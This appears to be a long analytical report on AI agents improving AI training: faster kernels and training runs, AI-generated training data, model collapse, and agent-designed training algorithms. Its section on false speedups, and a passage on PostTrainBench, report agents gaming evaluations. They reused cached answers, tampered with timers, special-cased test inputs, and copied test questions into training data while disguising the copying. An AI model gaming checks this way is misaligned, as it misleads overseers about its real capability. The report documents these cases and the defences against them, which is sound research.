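Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, a task that covers more than a single kernel. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

The starting code must have been very slow, because a program that still does the same operations can become 52x faster only if it originally used less than 2 percent of the chip's peak rate. Suppose a training step needs at least 1 millisecond of arithmetic, but the starting code takes 60 milliseconds because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. An agent that cuts this to 1.15 milliseconds makes the step 52x faster. If an engineer had already tuned the step to 2.5 milliseconds, the agent's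 final code would be only 2.2x faster. Companies tune their large training runs, so they start much closer to the second case.

Comparing the models with one another is more informative. Between May 2025 and April 2026, their result rose from below the skilled person's 4x speedup to 13 times that speedup. A single overlooked inefficiency can account for a large part of such a gain, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good an engineer. The human figure also doesn't measure how far a person would get in a week.

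### Tuning whole training runs

Gains are smaller on complete training set-ups. *InfraRSI* (2026) describes an agent system that changes the settings and source code of a training program. In tests on four open models with 8 or 16 GPUs, the system made training 1.83x faster on average and raised utilisation from 17.4 to 30.0 percent. Two other coding agents achieved speedups of 1.34x and 1.37x on the same models.

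The largest gain, 2.75x, came on a model that started at 6.4 percent utilisation. Part of it came from no longer recalculating intermediate results, which on its own would have needed 18 gigabytes more memory than the GPU had left. It worked only in combination with a change that freed 14 gigabytes, a compiler setting, and rewritten attention code. An agent that tests one change at a time would have abandoned the idea after the first crash. The best-tuned of the four models started at 29.3 percent and still gained 1.55x, reaching 45.4 percent. That is good even for a well-tuned run, although high utilisation is easier to reach on one machine than on thousands.

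The language models' predictions about which changes would help correlated negatively with the measured results. In one case, a model predicted that compilation would bring a gain of 2 percent, but it brought 55 percent. So agents working on training runs also depend on measurements, and each measurement of a run occupies many GPUs. *InfraRSI* gives typical search sizes of 10 to 20 trials for training set-ups, compared with hundreds or thousands for single kernels.

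Most of the winning changes concerned memory, compilation, kernels and communication settings, and few concerned parallelism, the way a run is split among chips. Programs that search for good ways to split a run existed before coding agents. FlexFlow (2019) tests random changes in a simulator, Google's GSPMD (2021) works out a full plan from a few human instructions, and Alpa (2022) treats the choice as a mathematical optimisation problem.

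*AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind built at Meta. For each operation in a model, the planner lists the valid ways to split the data among chips. It estimates the time for arithmetic and data exchange, then searches for the combination with the lowest total. Changing the split for just one or two operations can greatly affect training speed. For a model with 8 billion parameters on 32 GPUs, the researchers forced such changes and let the planner arrange the rest. The resulting plans took between 365 and 790 milliseconds per training step.

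On up to 128 H100s, the planner's plans ran faster than expert-written ones in 9 of 14 set-ups, by at most 18.3 percent. In the other five, they were no more than 3.6 percent slower. The two sets of plans ran on different software, which may explain part of the difference. The planner's main advantage is that it produces a new plan in less than four minutes. When Wang and colleagues increased the length of the training texts from 2,048 tokens to about 32,000, a new plan ran 51 percent faster than the old one.

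But AutoParallel is a conventional solver with no language model. Better language models would not improve it, so it can't form a self-improvement loop the way an agent could. There is much less evidence on agents that choose how to split work across GPUs than on agents that write kernels. The agent in *ASAP* (2025) could only choose one overall plan for a whole model and did not yet learn from its results. InfraRSI covers four models on at most 16 GPUs. Experiments are probably scarce partly because they are expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a survey by the AI company Hugging Face that tested 3,306 ways to split training on up to 512 GPUs. It cost about $469,000, and nearly half of the attempts ran out of memory.

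### False speedups

A program can pass its tests without doing the computation it was written for. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had made some kernels up to 100x faster. A user on X then showed that the 100x result came from exploiting the test program, which had computed the correct answer first and left it in memory. The new kernel was allocated the same memory for its output and returned the answer already there, so it passed the test in almost no time. Sakana AI withdrew the claim.

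Agents have since found many other ways to do this. Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on SOL-ExecBench and flagged 14.5 percent of the submissions. Some kernels did the calculation during the correctness check, stored the result and returned it during the timed runs. Others moved the work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer did not cover, or replaced the timing function.

Each of these tricks has led to a new check. The test program now gives the kernel fresh inputs at new memory addresses, clears the chip's cache before each timed run and verifies that the timing function has not been altered. It also limits how a kernel may run work in parallel, although this rules out some legitimate optimisations. A second language model reads the code for suspicious patterns, and people review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

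Narrow tests are another weakness. One KernelBench problem asks for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input shape and returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues therefore added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers. They also sped up the PyTorch baseline by turning on a standard setting that lets ordinary 32-bit multiplications use the Tensor Cores. Together, these changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43x to 0.88x. The slow baseline had inflated the results more than cheating had. On problems that combine several operations, the new setting alone lowered the average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85x.

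A real speedup can also be misleading if the task has changed. In *Sol-H3*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a video generator about 30x faster. AI agents rewrote its kernels, but the researchers also replaced 49 steps at full resolution with four at low resolution and three at full resolution. If compute depended only on the number of pixels processed, the new schedule alone would cut it about 12-fold. Li and colleagues warn against mixing the two kinds of gain when reporting speedups.

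Qu and colleagues put every kernel through 12 checks before relying on it. The checks catch numerical errors as well as cheating. One early kernel reached a 5.73x speedup and passed all the official tests, but its rounding errors were too large on other input shapes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17x, and the search then built on the corrected version until it reached 15.20x.

These checks can't prove a kernel correct. The median kernel has about 7,000 lines, agents write kernels faster than people can read them, and the available formal proof tools can't handle the B200's newest instructions. A wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing, which makes errors particularly dangerous in training, where a small one could affect every later step.

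### From faster code to better models

InfraRSI and Sol-H3 both call their method recursive self-improvement, but they improve the code rather than the language model that writes it. CompoundingKernel also used the same language model throughout. A system can still get better at searching by keeping a record of earlier attempts. On one model, InfraRSI reached a 1.82x speedup with lessons from other types of chip and 1.70x without them. Speed gains shrink as the code approaches the hardware limit. In Qu and colleagues' search, the first 2 percent of tested kernels brought 81 percent of the total gain.

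Anthropic's test shows that newer models are much better at writing fast code, as a self-improvement loop would require. But the models improved for many reasons, and none of these experiments measures how much AI-written code contributed.

The experiments also leave out much of what a training run needs. Only about 20 percent of the SOL-ExecBench problems involve the backward pass, which training requires and inference does not. InfraRSI compares losses only over short stretches of training, so it could miss an error that builds up over months. People also chose every problem and defined success. However, Google has put kernels from its AlphaEvolve agent into production, so some of these gains carry over to real systems.

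By a rough calculation, a loop based on code alone could raise a company's models by about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 16 that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose the company made all its training 1.83x faster, as in InfraRSI, and used the time saved for larger runs. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 7 points for each tripling of effective compute, it would gain about 4 points. Utilisation would then be 30 percent, and raising it to a realistic maximum of 80 percent would add about 6 more points, however good the next model was at writing kernels. The company's experiments and AI researchers would also run faster, but only up to the same ceiling. To keep going, the loop would need new chips or gains from data and algorithms.

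## Experiments in which AI selects or generates training data

The limit on gains from better data is harder to calculate than the limit on gains from faster code, which is set by the chip's peak rate. AI now does four kinds of data work: it filters human-written text, rewrites that text, generates problems with answers that a program or another model can check, and builds training environments, each with a task, a workspace and a verifier. Filtering and rewriting mainly serve pretraining, while problems and environments serve post-training.

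### Filtering and rewriting text

Having a large model read trillions of tokens would cost too much, so developers usually ask it to grade a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate the grades. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from 2024, researchers at Hugging Face had Llama 3 score about half a million web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. Their classifier went through 15 trillion tokens and kept the 1.3 trillion on pages that scored at least 3. To test the filter, they trained two models with just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent.

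People designed that filter, but *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could design one. Its main test used examples that pair images with text, so it is only an indirect guide to pretraining text. Agents had ten attempts to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and a fixed program trained and tested the model after each attempt. Random selection gave an average score of 31.9, the best published method 33.3, and Claude Opus 4.7's selection 33.7. Using all 665,000 examples gave 37.1. The agent's score is the best of its ten attempts, and the best of ten random selections reached 32.5, so luck explains part of the agent's lead over random selection.

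The agents mostly adjusted the proportions of different data sources. In one session that the paper describes in detail, only two of ten attempts tried a new type of method. When Kang and colleagues required every attempt to cite and adapt a published method, an agent combined two of them and beat the published baselines with a tenth as much data. Average results also kept improving up to 50 attempts. A company that runs short of text could therefore use some of its spare compute to search for better selections of training data.

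A model can recover text that a filter would discard by rewriting it, for example by turning a badly written page into a clear explanation or into questions and answers. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), Thao Nguyen and colleagues rewrote low-quality web documents and mixed the results with good original text. Compared with filtered web text alone, the mixture raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage point for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion. It also outperformed training on twice as much web text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens of the company's rewritten web text outperformed one with 8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had a commercial interest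 in the result.

### Generating problems and environments

Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and language models are poor at predicting which problems those are. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) had Kimi K2.6 write questions about computer science papers, then gave the questions to a weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion. The weak model averaged 0.68 and the strong one 0.70, so the questions barely distinguished between them.

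Their agent therefore tests each question before accepting it. If the weak model scores too high or the strong model too low, the agent tells the question writer what went wrong and asks for a new question. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. The weak model's average score fell to 0.46 and the strong model's rose to 0.77. On legal documents, the agent had to make the questions easier, because the first ones were so hard that the weak model often scored zero.

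Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model separately on 1,300 computer science questions of each kind. On a test of ordinary questions, its score rose from 0.630 to 0.727 with ordinary training data and to 0.774 with the agent's data. On a test of the agent's harder questions, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 with ordinary data and to 0.632 with the agent's data. The agent's 1,300 training questions took far more compute to produce than the ordinary ones. Kimi K2.6 also wrote the questions and graded the answers both during training and on the final tests, so the weak model may partly have learned to give answers that this particular grader scores highly.

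Environments are harder to build because the agent has to write the verifier too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, gave agents 45 minutes to write one task for a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent saw an existing task and records of the target model's attempts at it. The score is a product:

$$\text{score} = \text{gate} \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{quality}$$

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a verifier that never checks the result, or if the task merely copies the original with new names. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures how many of the target model's known weak points the task exercises.

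The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 out of 1. Its tasks were usually well aimed, with a quality of 0.967 among those that passed the other two tests, but only 21 percent had a suitable difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only agent that wrote tasks for itself, got the difficulty right most often, in 12 cases. Seven of those 12 failed the gate, and its score of 0.097 was the lowest. Staying close to the original task is an easy way to match its difficulty, and the gate is partly meant to catch tasks that do so.

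Giving the strongest agent four times as much time improved its score substantially, while the cost of a usable task hardly changed. A company could therefore use more compute to produce more environments, but each one would not be cheaper. Luo and colleagues judge each task against acceptance criteria and do not train a model on it, so their score does not measure how much a model would improve from training on these tasks.

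### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each model in a chain learns from the previous model's output. A model that learns from a finite sample of text misses some rare things and underestimates how common others are. Its output contains fewer of them, so a second model trained on that output has fewer still to learn from. Once something has disappeared, no later model in the chain can recover it. Each model also learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

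For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and each model writes 1,000 documents for the next. The chance that none of those documents mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the fact has a 73 percent chance of disappearing within five generations and an 84 percent chance within ten.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, the models degraded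 only slightly.

In the main experiment, each generation's data replaced the last, which is not how developers work. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when synthetic data joins the existing data instead. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with replacement but stayed stable with accumulation. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the paper also proves why. With replacement, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the new errors of generation $i$ enter a pool $i$ times as large as the original dataset, so they add only $1/i^2$ as much:

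$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

Accumulating data takes more and more training compute because the pool keeps growing. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained each model only on a fixed-size sample from the pool. Performance declined, but slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model.

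Recursive self-improvement requires models to get better, not just avoid collapse, and in the accumulation proof later models never beat the first one. A model trained on a random sample of its own output gets only information it already contained, plus sampling errors. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes synthetic text as largely repeating what the model already contains. To improve, a model trained on its own output therefore needs information from outside the loop.

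A verifier can supply outside information. If a model writes 100 programs and a test suite rejects 90, the remaining 10 carry information the model did not have about which of its attempts work. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that such selection can prevent collapse even when the verifier makes mistakes. When a model rewrites a document, the outside information comes from the original. For the questions in *Autodata*, it comes from published papers and stronger models.

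### Agents that run the data work themselves

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on a job done at companies that train models: deciding which data to make, training a model on it, studying the result and trying again. All four worked on the same Qwen base model, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The agents could change the training data and a few settings, while everything else, including the training program and the tests, stayed fixed. Each run had a budget of 16 hours and $500.

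| Test | Untrained model | Best agent | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12% | 46% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 22% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1% | 20% | 6% |

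No agent was best at everything, and in four of the 24 runs the training made the model worse. The comparison does not include human researchers. Meng and colleagues ran each combination once and used the same test problems to choose the best version and to score it, so the results may be somewhat too high.

In 14 of the 24 runs (58 percent), a later attempt beat the agent's first valid one. This is weak evidence of learning, because the median run had 4.5 valid attempts, and if the scores of four or five attempts fell in random order, a later one would beat the first in 75 to 80 percent of runs. Meng and colleagues also emphasise that 18 of the 23 runs that continued past their best attempt ended with a worse one, but by definition none of them could have ended with a better one. On average, the agents may have gained more from trying several times than from understanding the feedback. In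 one exception, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 percent on the mathematics test for eight attempts and then jumped to 55 percent.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let AI agents control all of post-training. In each run, an agent had ten hours, one H100 and internet access to raise the score of a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on one test, using any data and any method. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the post-trained versions released by the models' developers.

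Those releases are an imperfect human baseline because their developers used thousands of GPU hours and wanted models that were good at many things, while the agents had ten hours and a single target. On function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software, one agent brought Google's Gemma 3 to 89 percent, above the official version's 67. But much of the agents' overall gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt raised the average to 18.1, about two thirds of the way to Opus 4.6's result.

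Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 percent on one of the base models, while the untrained model scored 4.5 percent and the official version scored 44.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed 79 percent of the gap between those two versions, whereas Opus 4.6 closed 36 percent across all four base models in March.

Some agents cheated, and Rank and colleagues found 23 cases among newly tested agents in which the training data probably contained test questions. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs, and once added a suffix to the names of copied functions, apparently to hide the copying. The researchers gave each flagged run the untrained model's score. A company whose agents choose training data would need similar checks, because copied questions raise the test score without making the model more capable.

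*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 of the benchmark's runs to see whether agents revise their plans. It counted any change of training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a new strategy. Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1 percent. The initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of a model's parameters, while Codex usually trained a small set of them.

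Lim and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed problems. With this help, it closed 75 percent of the gap to the official model, up from 49 percent, on three tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The main agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details, such as settings and output formats, but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. In one run, the main agent wrote the program for a reinforcement-learning stage but never started it.

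A single human instruction halfway through a run did help. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers copied one run at its midpoint and told the agent in one copy to switch to a named alternative plan. That copy scored higher on all three, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its plan every time. The experiment shows that the agent could carry out a better plan, but not how often switching helps, because the researchers chose both the moment and the alternative and tested only one run per benchmark. They also used an older model, leaving out Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because these gave erratic results or trained on test questions.

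Agents can also do this work on larger models. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a system that post-trained models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters from start to finish. Only the smallest model could be compared with a public human result, and only on one leaderboard.

### Whether gains build up over several rounds

In a data-level loop, a model would write problems, learn from them and then write better ones. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them. They had no answer key, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests, most of them in the first round. As the problems got harder, the share of the solver's most common answers that were actually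 correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

Labels degrade because a model needs harder problems as it improves. It gets more of these wrong, so wrong answers make up more of the accepted data even if the verifier is as accurate as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, the verifier accepts 57 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so 88 percent of the new training data is right. If the model answers only 20 of 100 harder problems correctly, the verifier accepts 19 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and the share falls to 54 percent.

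In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a model on small programming puzzles that it wrote itself, using a Python interpreter as an exact verifier of the answers. The average score on coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Larger models gained more, as a self-improvement loop would need, but the method only works for problems whose answers can be checked by running code.

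How much a teacher model's ability limits its student depends on what the student learns from. A student that imitates unchecked answers copies the teacher's mistakes. A student trained only on answers that pass an exact verifier can surpass the teacher, but the teacher still has to succeed sometimes. If the teacher solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one solution. If it succeeds once in a million, the same 100 attempts have a 0.01 percent chance, and the compute needed to find a solution becomes impractical.

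In *RSIBench-Data*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the example solutions for every agent, and the student was a much weaker model. Part of the student's improvement from 12 to 46 percent on software bugs therefore probably came from Opus's knowledge. A company could not repeat that part of the gain with its best model as the student.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making new ones, but that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement. Meng and colleagues came closer to a real loop in a small experiment where Kimi K2.6 chose training data for itself. It had 20 hours and $2,000 to improve its score on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro. Even a success would have been only one round of self-improvement, because every attempt started from the original model and the improved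 version never took over the research.

The original model solved 33 percent. The agent's first evaluated attempt scored 8 percent because a conversion error had removed the results of the model's commands from the training examples. The agent found the error, changed its data and reached 21 percent. It then suspected that training itself was lowering the score, so it trained the model for one step on a single 39-token example. This should have changed almost nothing, yet the model scored 22 percent. Chance or the way the trained versions ran may therefore explain part of the gap to 33 percent. The agent submitted this barely trained version as its best.

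## Experiments in which AI designs training algorithms

In most of the data experiments, the training program stayed fixed. An agent that can rewrite this program may have more room for improvement, because nobody can calculate an upper limit for training algorithms as engineers can for a chip. Chi and colleagues argue that if self-improvement compounds, most of the compounding has to come from better algorithms. A better algorithm improves every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

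### What counts as a new algorithm

In its simplest form, an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters with the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Gradient descent updates a model's parameters $w$ by subtracting $\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Changing $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.02 is tuning, and computing $g$ in half the time is faster code. Replacing $g$ with something else makes a new optimiser, such as Muon, which dates from 2024. If the gradient for a matrix of parameters is 100 times larger in one direction than in another, gradient descent moves 100 times further in the first direction, while Muon moves about equally far in both.

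A new objective changes the loss that the optimiser minimises, and a new architecture changes the model itself. Schedules, which vary quantities such as the learning rate during training, are harder to classify. Lowering the learning rate a little earlier is tuning, but a rule that sets it from the observed loss is closer to a new algorithm.

DiscoPOP is an early case of an objective that a language model designed. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Chris Lu and colleagues started from DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. If $x$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer, DPO's loss is log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which falls steadily as $x$ grows. GPT-4 wrote alternative losses as code and saw how well a model trained with each one performed before writing the next. The best of about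 100 candidates mixed DPO's loss with a simpler one:

$$(1-s)\log(1+e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}$$

Every pair of answers starts at $x = 0$. As $x$ increases towards the better answer, the loss rises from 0.85 to 0.87 at $x = 0.1$ before it starts to fall. Few people would have added such a bump on purpose, but the objective also worked well on tasks that were not part of the search. Later experiments let agents rewrite whole training programs instead of a single formula.

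### AI4AI-Bench

In August 2026, Chi and colleagues published AI4AI-Bench, which tests whether agents can improve ten existing training programs. The programs cover ten kinds of algorithm, including reinforcement learning, DPO and pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parameters. An agent has four hours on one NVIDIA B300 chip to change the code, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then keep only the agent's code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with a test the agent could not run. They run and score the original program in the same way.

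The original program scores 0.1. For a result that beats it, the score is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\text{improvement over the original}}{\text{largest possible improvement}}$$

For example, one agent's pruning program lowered the model's loss from 3.98 to 2.79, 30 percent of the way to zero, and scored 0.37. Scores look low partly because the top of the scale is often unreachable. In this case it is a loss of zero, which no language model can reach.

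Chi and colleagues tested six systems: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They ran most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 attempts (43 percent), the agent made the program worse or produced no usable model.

Results varied greatly between tasks, as these six show:

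| Task and measure | Original program | Best result | Configurations that beat the original (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, coding problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |
| Distillation from a larger model, mathematics problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, Sokoban puzzles solved | 17% | 100% | 17 |
| DPO, instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 22 |
| Pruning, perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |
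| Averaging of 72 models, images recognised | 68.6% | 70.1% | 28 |

The biggest gains have explanations that would not apply to every training run. The agents with perfect Sokoban scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy it, which is possible only when a program can find the right answer. On the pruning task, the original program does no training, while one of the best submissions fine-tuned the model after pruning it, so part of its gain came from extra computation. Almost no agent improved fine-tuning, which is a much more mature technique.

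Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 (54 percent) changed only settings of the run, such as its length, its learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned. A third of the 263 changed the loss, and a quarter added a new source of supervision. The 122 include 21 submissions that changed the training data, so the category is somewhat broader than algorithm design.

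Submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without the Sokoban task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may explain only part of the gap. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of submissions with such changes from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The benchmark has no human baseline, so these scores can't be compared with what a skilled researcher would achieve in the same four hours.

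### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison between AI and people. It is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR (April 2026) traced where the idea behind each record came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6x. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from inventions. Some of the gains came from faster code, including 30 percent that one contributor gained by switching to a new PyTorch feature for attention.

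Agents improved quickly at this task. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published in 2025, agents received an earlier record's code, sometimes with a description of the next improvement, and still struggled to reproduce that improvement. By March 2026, the contest's official history listed four records credited to AI agents, each with a human partner. Two came from better kernels, one from changes to the architecture and the way the chips shared the work, and one from a new schedule. The agent behind the new schedule also found that one of the code's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four ideas as fairly shallow, but they did not look very different from recent human records. The teams did not report how many attempts failed or how much compute they used.

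In June 2026, the start-up Recursive reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8 percent. The system started from the result of years of community work, and its own contribution was small. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, which would make Recursive's gain worth about $7,000. An Amazon executive described the results more favourably in the Amazon press release about Recursive's $410 million computing deal, saying they had "outpaced years of community-driven optimization".

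METR based that estimate mainly on interviews with two frequent contributors, and used it to measure agents. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. In July, METR (2026) reported six agent runs that started from record 78. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, although the agents had spent more than $10,000. With $3,000, either the agent or a person would make training about 1.2 percent faster, and with a larger budget the person would achieve more.

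GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress too, but it disappeared when METR retested their final programs. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will sometimes keep one that was fast by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more careful set-up would have needed fewer. The study did not test teams of people and agents, which might do better than either alone.

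### Agents against the human optimiser record

A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimiser, schedules, starting values and a few settings, so faster code does not help. Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on this version for two weeks in May, and the agents did about 10,000 runs (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. However, the agents had help from people, because the last round of the search started from public submissions to the contest as well as the agents' own best versions (Prime Intellect, *experiments-autonomous-speedrunning*). In another round, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline, according to a company post quoted on Trendshift.

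Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment in August, in which the company tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times and reach an average loss slightly below the target, a result that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

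| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 beat the best human result from May in less than nine days without being able to look anything up, though it may have learned some of the relevant ideas from its training data. The ranking of the models in the middle is less certain, because two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is 8 percent of the gap. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

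Most models proposed similar ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Late in its run, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

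No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models or the contest were the limit. This may matter less than it seems, because inventions accounted for only 1.6x of the 31x speedup in the human record. But the contestants imported techniques from researchers elsewhere. A loop that ran without people would have to produce its own new techniques, and these experiments provide little evidence that agents can do so.

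### Autoresearch and the tuning of settings

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) made this kind of search easy to try. An agent gets a single file of training code, can change any part of it, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. Chi and colleagues cite a controlled study by Fabio Ferreira and co-authors, who found that the agent's edits behaved largely like a search for better settings, even though it was free to rewrite the algorithm. Two standard methods for tuning settings, CMA-ES and TPE, did this better without a language model.

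On the same task, Recursive reported that its system reached the previous best loss 1.3x faster. Whether such a gain comes from tuning or from a new idea makes no difference to a single training run, but it matters in a self-improvement loop, because tuning yields little more once the settings are close to their best values, and further progress then requires changing the algorithm. New algorithms also bring new settings to tune, so a system can alternate between tuning and changing the algorithm.

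### Whether an improved agent is better at improving agents

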